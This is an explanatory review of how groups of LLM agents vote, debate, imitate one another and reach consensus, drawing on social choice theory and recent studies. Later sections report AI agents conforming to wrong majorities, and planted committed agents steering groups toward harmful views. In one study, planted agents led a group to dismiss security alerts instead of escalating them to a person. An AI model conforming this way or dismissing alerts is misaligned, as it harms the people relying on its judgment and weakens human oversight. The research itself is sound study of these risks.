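Combining different models helps more when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Liu had one model write twelve solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing among them. On 30 competition maths problems, the most common answer among the twelve was right 11 times. A panel of four models from different developers, each of which solved the problem once, picked the right answer 17 times. On graduate science questions, the panel's advantage was under three percentage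 points, which could be chance. Models are more likely to make the same mistake on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong options, than on a calculation, where an error can lead to almost any number. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the maths problems, 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad exam with ten options each.

No voting rule can pick an answer that no member gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of competition maths problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. In these tests, combining models rarely beat using the best single one. On the Colombian exam, by contrast, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4%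 of the questions, but the vote missed some of those right answers.

### Debate or a plain vote

Discussion might help a group find the right answer, since a member who knows it can explain it to the others. In the usual design for LLM agents, often called multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds they vote.

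Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote on the answers given before any discussion. They used five copies of the same small model and seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
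|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With both models, a plain vote was more accurate on average than debate. The biggest gap was in arithmetic, where five Qwen agents got 99% right by voting immediately and 67% after five rounds of debate. Debate did improve Qwen's accuracy by two or three points on medical and common-sense questions.

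Choi and colleagues explain the lack of progress with a simple model that represents an agent's beliefs as an urn of balls. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so if the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the agent is right 60% of the time. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has read. If it reads five answers from agents who are also right 60% of the time, it adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average. The share of right balls may drift up or down in a particular debate, but the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result holds when an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is.

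So debate makes the agents' answers more alike without changing each agent's expected accuracy. A vote gains accuracy when the agents' errors are independent, and after a debate they no longer are. This helps explain why debating first can be worse than voting at once.

The agents in this model only count answers, however, so they learn nothing from a good argument. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real agents can. They took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier debates, deleted every mention of the answer and matched the arguments in length. Agents that read the correct argument leaned further towards the right answer than agents that read the incorrect one. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66%. Agents can respond to reasons, then, at least when someone supplies good ones.

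According to Zhao and colleagues, debate beats voting when at least one agent has found the right answer, the majority has not, and the others can recognise it when they see it. The gains must also outweigh the cases in which a correct majority abandons its answer during debate. In their tests with Qwen3-4B, a debate among four agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among twenty separate answers using a similar amount of computing. Most of that gain came from 60 moral questions, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. Scores on competition maths hardly changed, because the vote was already right more than 90% of the time. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B, debate did better on science, computing and accounting questions but slightly worse on maths and moral questions.

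Agents can also improve a group's odds of being right by stating how sure they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if confidence is correlated with being right, and agents give more weight to confident answers, belief in the right answer rises on average. If the agents are confidently wrong, the same weighting should do harm.

A debate between unequal partners mostly helps the weaker one. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), Ruan, Wang and colleagues let the small model Llama 3.1-8B exchange reasoning with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. On competition maths, the small model's score rose from 3% to 54%, while the strong one's rose from 70% to 72%. Someone who knew which model was stronger could have asked that model alone and done almost as well.

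The rule for ending a discussion affects the result too. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents discuss a question and then either vote among their proposed answers or keep revising one answer until enough of them accepted it. Consensus did slightly better on factual exams, for example 54% against 52% on a general-knowledge test. Voting did far better on long murder mysteries, 55% against 28%. Consensus groups settled after 1.4 rounds on average, and Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting did better on the mysteries because it kept several lines of reasoning open. Longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on the one set of questions where they varied its length, while adding agents slightly raised accuracy.

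These experiments used small models, mostly with four to eight billion parameters. Stronger models may judge arguments better, but they leave fewer errors to correct.

### When to stop, and when not to act

A debate that stops at the first majority may produce a wrong answer. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a question about prime numbers. After they read one another's reasoning, one switches from 17 to 13, giving the correct answer a majority. The researchers' system, Aegean, waits until a set number of agents have given the same answer for a set number of rounds in a row. With both numbers set to two, it continues past the first majority for 17 and stops once 13 has held for two rounds. Aegean also stops waiting for slow agents once enough have agreed, so it finished between 1.2 and 20 times faster than other methods, with accuracy within 2.5%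 of theirs.

Ruan and colleagues prove that answers under this rule never get worse from round to round. The proof assumes that an agent who reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. That assumption failed in Choi's arithmetic debates, where an agent proposed the right answer almost every time but the groups still abandoned it in a third of cases. A stable majority may also come from agents conforming to one another, or from an outsider who planted several agents in the group.

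The alternative is to let the group decline to answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate ten-option exam questions for four rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 24% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, and a system that acts whenever its agents agree would have acted on all of those wrong answers.

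In Wang and colleagues' method, each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them and lists the options whose average exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues used questions with known answers to set the threshold so that the right option stays on the list about 95% of the time. The system acts on the option if only one remains, and passes the list to a person if several do.

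After the last round, this rule held back 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. In law the agents were so often confident and wrong that the threshold fell to 0.3%. On average seven of the ten options stayed on the list, and the system settled only 6% of the questions by itself. In maths it settled 98%, but it held back only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top option averages at least 95%, did almost as well overall, holding back 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. The advantage of the more elaborate method is a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer, but the guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance, not if the system stops as soon as one option is left.

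### When the questions are connected

So far each group has had one question to answer. When a group votes on connected questions, the majority's answers can be inconsistent. In the example of the three friends, the Thai restaurant and the last bus, a majority accepted each premise, but only Ana accepted the conclusion that they could eat there. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that replacing majority rule with another voting rule does not solve the problem. They looked for a procedure that

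- works for any consistent judgements the members may hold,
- counts all members equally,
- treats every proposition by the same rule, and
- gives a group view that is consistent and complete, meaning that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation.

No procedure does all of this when the group has to judge two premises and whether both are true.

The example of the three friends shows why. If all members count equally and all propositions are treated the same way, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts both premises but also accepts "we can't eat there", which Ben and Chloe believe and which contradicts the premises. If two are not enough, the group accepts neither "the restaurant is open" nor "we can't eat there", since each has two supporters. To be complete, it must then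 accept that the restaurant is closed and that they can eat there, which is also a contradiction.

The group can avoid inconsistent judgements by treating premises and conclusions differently. In a premise-based procedure, the friends vote on each premise and deduce the conclusion, so they set off for the restaurant. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether they can eat there, so they stay at home, and the group has no view on the bus or the opening hours.

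The jury theorem helps compare the two. Suppose members are right 60% of the time about each premise and all errors are independent. The table shows how often the group reaches the right conclusion.

| | Both premises are true | Only one premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, premise-based | 42% | 77% |
| Three members, conclusion-based | 30% | 85% |
| 101 members, premise-based | 96% | 98% |
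| 101 members, conclusion-based | under 1% | almost 100% |

When both premises are true, a member accepts both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). That is less than half, so a large group voting on the conclusion almost always gets it wrong. But the conclusion-based procedure is better at avoiding a false "yes", which may matter more if the question is whether to convict somebody.

Premise-based voting rewards lying about the premises. Ben believes the trip is pointless. If he votes that the bus doesn't run late enough, although he believes it does, that premise fails and the friends stay at home. Somebody also has to decide which propositions count as premises, and that choice can determine the result.

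If the friends also vote on a third premise, that the restaurant has a free table, and each doubts a different one of the three, every premise passes by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, the group then concludes that they can eat there, although none of them believes it. A group that keeps its judgements consistent will sometimes have to hold a view like this, which we cannot infer from its members' views on the same question. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit use this to argue that a group organised to keep its judgements reliably consistent, and to act on them, is an agent in its own right.

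A sceptic can reply that these are just three people voting and applying a rule they chose. A spreadsheet could count the votes and draw the inference just as consistently, and few people would call it an agent. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. But they argue that what such a group will do next is easier to predict from what follows from its earlier commitments than from what most members want. The sceptic can accept that this makes talk of group agents useful and still deny that there is any agent besides the three friends. The disagreement matters most when something goes wrong. If the friends find the door locked, each can truthfully say that they never thought the plan would work, and List and Pettit would hold the group responsible as well as its members.

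## Consensus by imitation

A group can come to agree without a vote, a leader or anyone intending a group decision. This can happen when each member repeatedly looks at what some of the others think and moves towards their views.

### Averaging one another's opinions

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple version of this process. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they pay attention to, including their own:

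x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding how much to spend on a friend's birthday present. Ana and Chloe never talk to each other, so each gives half the weight to her own figure and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter to each of theirs.

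| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £20 | £40 | £100 |
| After one round | £30 | £50 | £70 |
| After two rounds | £40 | £50 | £60 |

In the first round, for example, Ben moves to ¼ × £20 + ½ × £40 + ¼ × £100 = £50. The gap between Ana's and Chloe's figures halves every round, and all three figures approach £50.

The friends don't end up at the plain average of their starting figures, £53.33, because both women listen to Ben. His starting figure has a weight of one half in the result, and theirs have a weight of one quarter each. If Ben had started at £100 and Chloe at £40, they would have approached £65.

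The process always leads to agreement if everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, and somebody gives some weight to their own opinion. Two pairs of people may settle on different figures if each pair ignores the other. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion completely will swap figures for ever. The speed depends on the eigenvalue of the table of weights with the second-largest absolute value. In the example that value is ½, so the disagreement halves each round. The closer it is to 1, the longer agreement takes. In other models people ignore opinions too far from their own, which can leave the group in separate camps.

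### Where language models end up

LLM agents sometimes behave much as DeGroot described. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents that had to agree on a number mostly moved to the average of the numbers they saw. Models have little reason to prefer one bare number over another, but they often favor one side on topics that people argue about.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. Each agent started out in favour of the topic, neutral or against it. It read only its neighbours' messages and was told how much weight to give its own earlier view. A separate model scored every message from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

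Over 315 runs the agents usually ended close together, with an average standard deviation of 0.083. When the instructions left out the weights, the final spread was twice as large. Disagreement shrank at about the speed DeGroot's model predicts, but the model could not predict where the agents would end up. Its forecasts of "for", "neutral" or "against" were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Discussions of Bitcoin tended to drift against it and discussions of veganism tended to drift in favour, even when most agents had started on the other side.

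In these runs, the network affected how fast the agents agreed, and the language model's own leanings largely determined what they agreed on. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured such leanings directly in eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar gave an agent a claim, the probability it had assigned to the claim and another agent's probability, then recorded its revised probability. In DeGroot's model, the revised probability must lie between the first two. The language models sometimes went outside that range, and sometimes moved away from the other agent's probability.

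Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents that updated the way the models had when measured. The shape of the network explained almost none of the variation in where the agents ended up. In simulations based on four of the eight models, the agents became confident of false claims. A weak bias is enough to cause this. If each round raises the group's average confidence by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% reaches 100% after 70 rounds.

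Some models do average opinions faithfully when they have no leaning on the topic. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) used a neutral topic to avoid such leanings, and groups of DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly. Mistral Large agents followed it least closely of the models tested.

### The majority force

An agent that has to choose between two options can only become more or less likely to choose what most of the others have chosen, since it can't move part of the way towards them. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) measured this tendency in ten models in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, which they first posted in 2024 and later published in *Science Advances*.

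Half of the agents started with one option and half with the other. The options were arbitrary letters such as k and z, because models tend to choose a word like "yes" whatever the other agents choose. At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and prompted it to pick an option to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to agree.

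Let m be option A's lead as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents hold A and 20 hold B, m is 10/50, or 0.2. In every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that the next agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through the origin. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at a very high β it always joins the majority. The table shows the formula's results for different values.

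| β | Chance that the next agent chooses A, when 60% hold A | Majority's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 93% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 98% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 99.7% |

When β is 1 or less, an agent is less likely to choose A than A's share of the group whenever A has a majority, so the majority shrinks and the group drifts back to an even split. When β is above 1, a small lead for A grows, because the probability that an agent chooses A is higher than A's current share. The lead stops growing where the curve flattens out. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

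A group can have a lasting majority without reaching full agreement. At β = 2, an agent that sees everyone else holding A has a 1.8% chance of choosing B. A group of 50 therefore has about one dissenter at a time and soon becomes unanimous, if briefly, while a group of 1,000 has about 18, who would all have to switch to A at the same time. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents can reach unanimity in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

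In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold. Beyond it, the expected time to agree grows exponentially.

In groups of 50, where each agent chose ten times on average, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The estimated critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tried. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from the figures about the limits of current ones.

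De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026) puts the number at 150 to 200. By that standard, two of the models could coordinate in larger groups than people can without formal rules. But the experiment had no human participants, and maintaining relationships is a different task from choosing between k and z. A fairer test would show the same list of letters to a thousand people.

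Among the ten models, those that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam could usually agree in larger groups. But agreement gets harder with more than two options. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none of them preferred any particular one. Even when every agent was honest, groups often ran out of time, and larger groups did worse.

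### The naming game

De Marzo's agents could see everyone's choice, but when people settle on a word for a new object, each of them usually hears only a few others use it. Researchers study this second situation with the naming game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the following version.

1. The program picks two agents at random.
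2. Each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both then see the two choices. They gain 100 points each if the words match and lose 50 each if they don't.
4. Each agent adds the encounter to its memory, which holds its last five.
5. The program picks another pair, and continues until at least 98% of recent encounters are matches.

Nobody rewards the agents for agreeing as a group. But an agent whose recent partners mostly said "her" is likely to say "her" next time, which adds another "her" to its next partner's memory. One word can spread through the whole population this way.

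Querying a language model at every encounter would be too expensive for thousands of agents, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, and ran the large simulations from those records. There are only 1,365 possible memories, because agents choose between two words and remember at most five encounters. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning. All the agents in a population were copies of one model.

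Before its first encounter, an agent's memory is empty, so its choice shows its individual preference. In populations of 24, interaction changed these preferences in three ways. The table shows examples that held for both Llama and GPT-4o.

| Pair of words | One agent with an empty memory | Populations of 24 agents |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | prefers "Mexican" | favour "Mexican" more strongly |
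| White, African | has no preference | favour "African" |
| straight, gay | prefers "straight" | favour "gay" |

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had already found that neutral agents could produce a biased population, but the reversals were new. They can happen because an agent chooses with an empty memory only once. Suppose agents start with "straight" 60% of the time, but choose "gay" 55% of the time when their memory holds equal numbers of both. In a small group, the opening choices may settle which word wins within a few encounters. In a larger group, memories stay mixed for longer, so the lean towards "gay" has time to overtake the early lead. Llama's reversal on this pair appeared only in groups of six or more.

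The word a population settled on could also depend on the model. Individual agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", populations that agreed chose "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and essentially always with a thousand. Luck in the early encounters matters less as the group grows, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". For two of the pairs, however, large Llama populations failed to settle on either word. A developer who tests only ten agents could therefore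 easily miss how a thousand would behave.

Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, which sounds more alarming than what they measured. They use "collective bias" to mean an extra tilt toward one of two options that are equally good in the game. They describe this bias as "internal to the coordination process" and say it does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

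A population can also mix models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. Its version of the game used meaningless five-letter labels, with one agent speaking and only the listener remembering. In groups of a single model, chance decided which label won. In mixed groups, each model's agents started with memories full of their own label, and the strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families. When twelve agents of a larger Claude model met twelve of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. For GPT-5 the figure was 67%. The labels of three similar-sized models from different families won about equally often.

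Minegishi and colleagues think stronger models win because they more consistently repeat the majority label in their own memory. Labels from other agents still enter that memory but have less effect on the model's output. The weaker models therefore switch labels first, even though the label carries no information and there is no correct answer.

### When a debate settles too early

Imitation can also push a group into a bad decision. Okawa (2026) tested this on two practical tasks in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios, and Okawa measured how much they put into US shares. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers written by the two models, and Okawa measured how much they favoured their own model's answers. The agents debated for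 several rounds in both tasks.

The result depended heavily on temperature, a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. At low temperatures, the agents' initial leanings became a group consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios earned less, and the judges agreed less often with human ratings. Higher temperatures made the groups less likely to settle on their initial leanings.

Okawa explains this with the magnet equation again, replacing β with an agent's tendency to conform, multiplied by the number of others it reads and divided by the temperature. When this quantity passes about 1, a small shared bias can become the view of the whole group. Designers can therefore reduce the risk by letting each agent read fewer others or by raising the temperature. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek showed weaker biased consensus than three copies of one model. On the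 practical tasks, mixing temperatures reduced bias and improved performance.

The evidence on temperature is inconsistent, though. De Marzo and colleagues varied it between 0.2 and 1.0 and saw no substantial change in how agents followed the majority. Okawa's estimates also suggest that GPT-4.1 models tend to go slightly against other agents, while the GPT-4 models in De Marzo's experiment followed them strongly. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a majority force measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

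People conform in groups too, but they usually examine a proposal before they accept it. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared how discussions unfold in groups of LLM agents and groups of people. When an agent asked the others for their opinions, they tended to agree at once, skipping the stage in which people develop and question an idea. This "affirmation-first" pattern, as Knop and colleagues call it, fits the results of Shao's card puzzle, where LLM groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups and were often wrong.

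Agents may also give up an answer that is obviously right. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later experiment by De Marzo's group with simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matches a third. Models that were always right when asked alone began to give the wrong answer after reading that other participants had chosen it.

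### Influence or prior belief?

If ten copies of a model discuss whether the Earth is flat and all conclude that it isn't, they may not have influenced one another, because each copy could have reached that answer alone. In that case, the agreement comes from the model they share, and a researcher who reports it as social influence is mistaken.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a test for this. The researcher runs the same discussion from many different starting opinions and compares the group's average at the end with its average at the start. Yang's model of the process is

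final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p,

where p is the answer the model gives on its own and κ is how strongly that answer pulls on the group. If we plot the final averages against the starting ones, the slope of the line is 1 − κ. A slope near 1 means that the agents averaged their opinions, and a slope near 0 means that they ended at the model's own answer wherever they began.

For example, suppose two groups of agents estimate how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water. The correct figure is about 71%, but one group starts with an average estimate of 15% and the other with 90%. If the agents only average each other's estimates, both groups stay near where they started, but if the model's own knowledge outweighs the averaging, both end near 71%. Yang tested this with three facts and five models from 2026.

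| Model | Water on the Earth's surface | Water in the body | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On debatable questions, such as remote work and nuclear power, all four models Yang tested averaged their group's opinions faithfully. On whether the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points lower on a 100-point scale than they had started, while Gemini groups stayed where they were. Yang used these results to re-examine a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which had attributed consensus among LLM agents to a general bias towards accuracy. In Yang's view, the study did not separate real averaging on open questions from the effect of the models' prior beliefs on settled ones.

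Qwen's behaviour is better than Gemini's for anyone who wants correct answers, and is an artefact only in a study of how agents influence one another. By this test, much of the consensus that Yazici and colleagues found would also count as an artefact, since their agents' final view depended little on their starting views. The objection applies less to De Marzo's experiment, because arbitrary letters with shuffled names give the model no default answer.

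Yang also found that agents moved about as far towards a number with no speaker attached as towards a neighbour's opinion, so they may be treating both simply as evidence. An agent's response to one neighbour did not reliably predict how a group would behave. DeepSeek moved 43% of the way towards a single neighbour's number and Claude only 15%, but when six agents discussed a question in ordinary language, the Claude groups converged and the DeepSeek groups stayed split. Yang concludes that researchers should measure influence in the same kind of discussion they want to predict. These groups had only six to ten members, so larger ones might behave differently.

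In 2025, Barrie and Törnberg raised a related objection to naming game results like those of Ashery and colleagues. They argued that such results can't be told apart from data leakage, because the models may have read about such games in training and be reproducing the known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem for this kind of research but deny that it explains their main findings. The later reversals partly support them, because standard versions of the game don't produce reversals for a model to have memorised.

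Flint and colleagues' theory suggests that, for the naming game in large populations, the result of Yang's test would depend on the pair of words. For some pairs, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so if a few agents switch, others follow until everyone has switched. Those populations would end on the same word from almost any start. For other pairs, agreement on either word is stable, and a population would keep the less favoured word if enough agents already used it.

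## How a minority can move, block or fake a consensus

When the members of a group reach agreement by imitating each other, a few who refuse to imitate can pull the others to a new position or stop them from agreeing at all. They can also make it look as though most of the group already agrees on something.

### Moving a settled group

A committed minority is a set of members who never change their position. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large it must be to overturn a convention. The 194 participants were recruited into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't.

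Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a new one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the others switched only in the group with the extra one.

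A calculation shows how a committed quarter of a group can win over the rest. Suppose each person remembers the names their last twelve partners used, picks the more common one, and tosses a coin to break ties. At first only the committed members use the new name, but by chance a few of the others meet enough of them to switch. The table shows the share of the other members using the new name after each update.

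| | 20% are committed | 25% are committed |
|---|---|---|
| After one update | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| After two | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| After three | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| After ten | 1.6% | 15% |
| In the end | 1.6% | almost 100% |

When 25% of the group is committed to the new name, each batch of converts makes it common enough to win over another batch, but at 20% there are too few converts to produce many more. The tipping point lies between the two, and Centola and colleagues used their model to estimate it at about 24% for large groups with this length of memory. Longer memories raise the tipping point, but it stays well below half the group.

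Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and were paid to match, whereas people often care about the customs they follow.

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test with LLM agents in the naming game, where agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. There were two names, and every agent had only the first in memory when the committed agents joined with the second. In the table, the "stronger" name is the one that groups of agents running that model usually settle on when they start with empty memories.

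| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

One agent in 48 is 2% of the group, while 16 in 24 is 67%, a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any pressure. An attacker who pushes a group in the direction it already leans may therefore need very little help, and a threshold measured in one model is weak evidence about the threshold in another. These are old models, and each Llama 3 figure comes from only three runs.

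### Why a shift can outlast the pressure

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens after the committed agents leave. They used nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. As in the earlier experiment with arbitrary letters, each agent saw a list of the others' choices and picked a side. The probability of choosing opinion A followed nearly the same curve as before, with one added term:

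P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

As before, m is A's lead and β is the majority force. The new term, h, is the model's own leaning. If h is 0.1, an agent responds as though A's lead were ten percentage points larger than it is.

A group of 50 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 has two stable states, and its starting split determines which one it reaches. If the agents start evenly split, the leaning tips them towards A, and about 99% end up there. But if more than about 60% start with B, the pull of the majority outweighs the leaning, and the group settles with about 97% on B.

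If enough agents who always choose B join a group that has settled on A, they can switch it to B. According to the theory, most of the original agents stay with A when 14 join, but with 15, a majority for A is no longer stable and the group switches. When the 15 leave, the original agents keep choosing B because each still sees a list full of Bs. Physicists call this hysteresis. Six agents who always choose A would bring the group back, since it leaned toward A to begin with.

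A strong leaning prevents the lock-in. Two stable states exist only if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, and at β = 1.5 it is about 0.14. By this test, groups could get stuck on the side they did not favour for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents on that side. Whether the groups stayed there or moved back mostly matched the formula's predictions.

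The number of agents needed varies widely, and for some pairs less than a tenth of the group was enough. In one example, the researchers added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the group moved from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" and stayed there. When they added 225 agents who opposed renewable energy, the group went back to supporting it as soon as those agents left.

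De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles against its own leaning. When the choice is between cats and dogs, this has nothing to do with human values, but it would matter if the leaning came from safety training. Each agent could then pass a test alone and still go along with a harmful majority.

Some groups do recover once committed agents are removed. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide repeatedly whether to escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. They replaced six of the agents with committed ones that always dismissed it, then replaced those six with fresh agents after 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, dismissals returned on average close to their level before the committed agents joined.

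Magistrali and Shani attribute this to the group having a single stable state. From the agents' behaviour before any attack, they estimated that two groups whose dismissal rates were ten percentage points apart would be at most about nine points apart after the next update. The effect of a push therefore fades once the push stops, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a second stable state remains possible. The two studies are compatible, because Llama 3.1 8B also returned to its own leaning in De Marzo and colleagues' test on gender and sex, while Gemma did not.

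The same records from before the attack predicted the average effect of two, four or five committed agents to within one percentage point. Developers could use such records to find out, before any attack, how easily a group would give way. Letting the agents read one another's reasons was a less dependable defence. In one test, the attack added fewer dismissals when agents could do this, but they also dismissed more alerts without any attack, so they reached a lasting majority for dismissal sooner.

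### Blocking agreement

A member who only wants to prevent agreement can change position and tell different people different things. Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine agent" for a member that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. The honest members want a procedure that always brings them to the same decision, whatever the Byzantine agents send.

In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved when such a procedure exists. If all members can message one another directly, a group of N members can withstand B Byzantine agents only if

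N ≥ 3B + 1.

One liar among three people is therefore too many. Suppose Ana telephones Ben and Chloe to tell them which restaurant to go to. Ben hears "Thai" from Ana, but Chloe tells him that Ana said "pizza" to her. Either Chloe is lying or Ana told them different things, and Ben can't tell which. If Chloe is the liar, Ben must follow Ana to the Thai restaurant, so a safe rule requires him to go where Ana told him. The same rule requires Chloe to go where Ana told her. But if Ana is the liar, Ben and Chloe will then go to different restaurants.

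A fourth friend, Dan, solves the problem. Ben, Chloe and Dan each tell the other two what Ana said, and each goes to the place named in at least two of the three reports. If Chloe lies, Ben still has "Thai" from both Ana and Dan. If Ana lies, the other three are honest and compare the same three reports, so they all reach the same answer. A group of ten can withstand three liars this way, though it needs more rounds of messages. The limit exists because the friends can't prove what Ana told them. If Ana had to sign her messages and nobody could forge her signature, Chloe could not misreport them.

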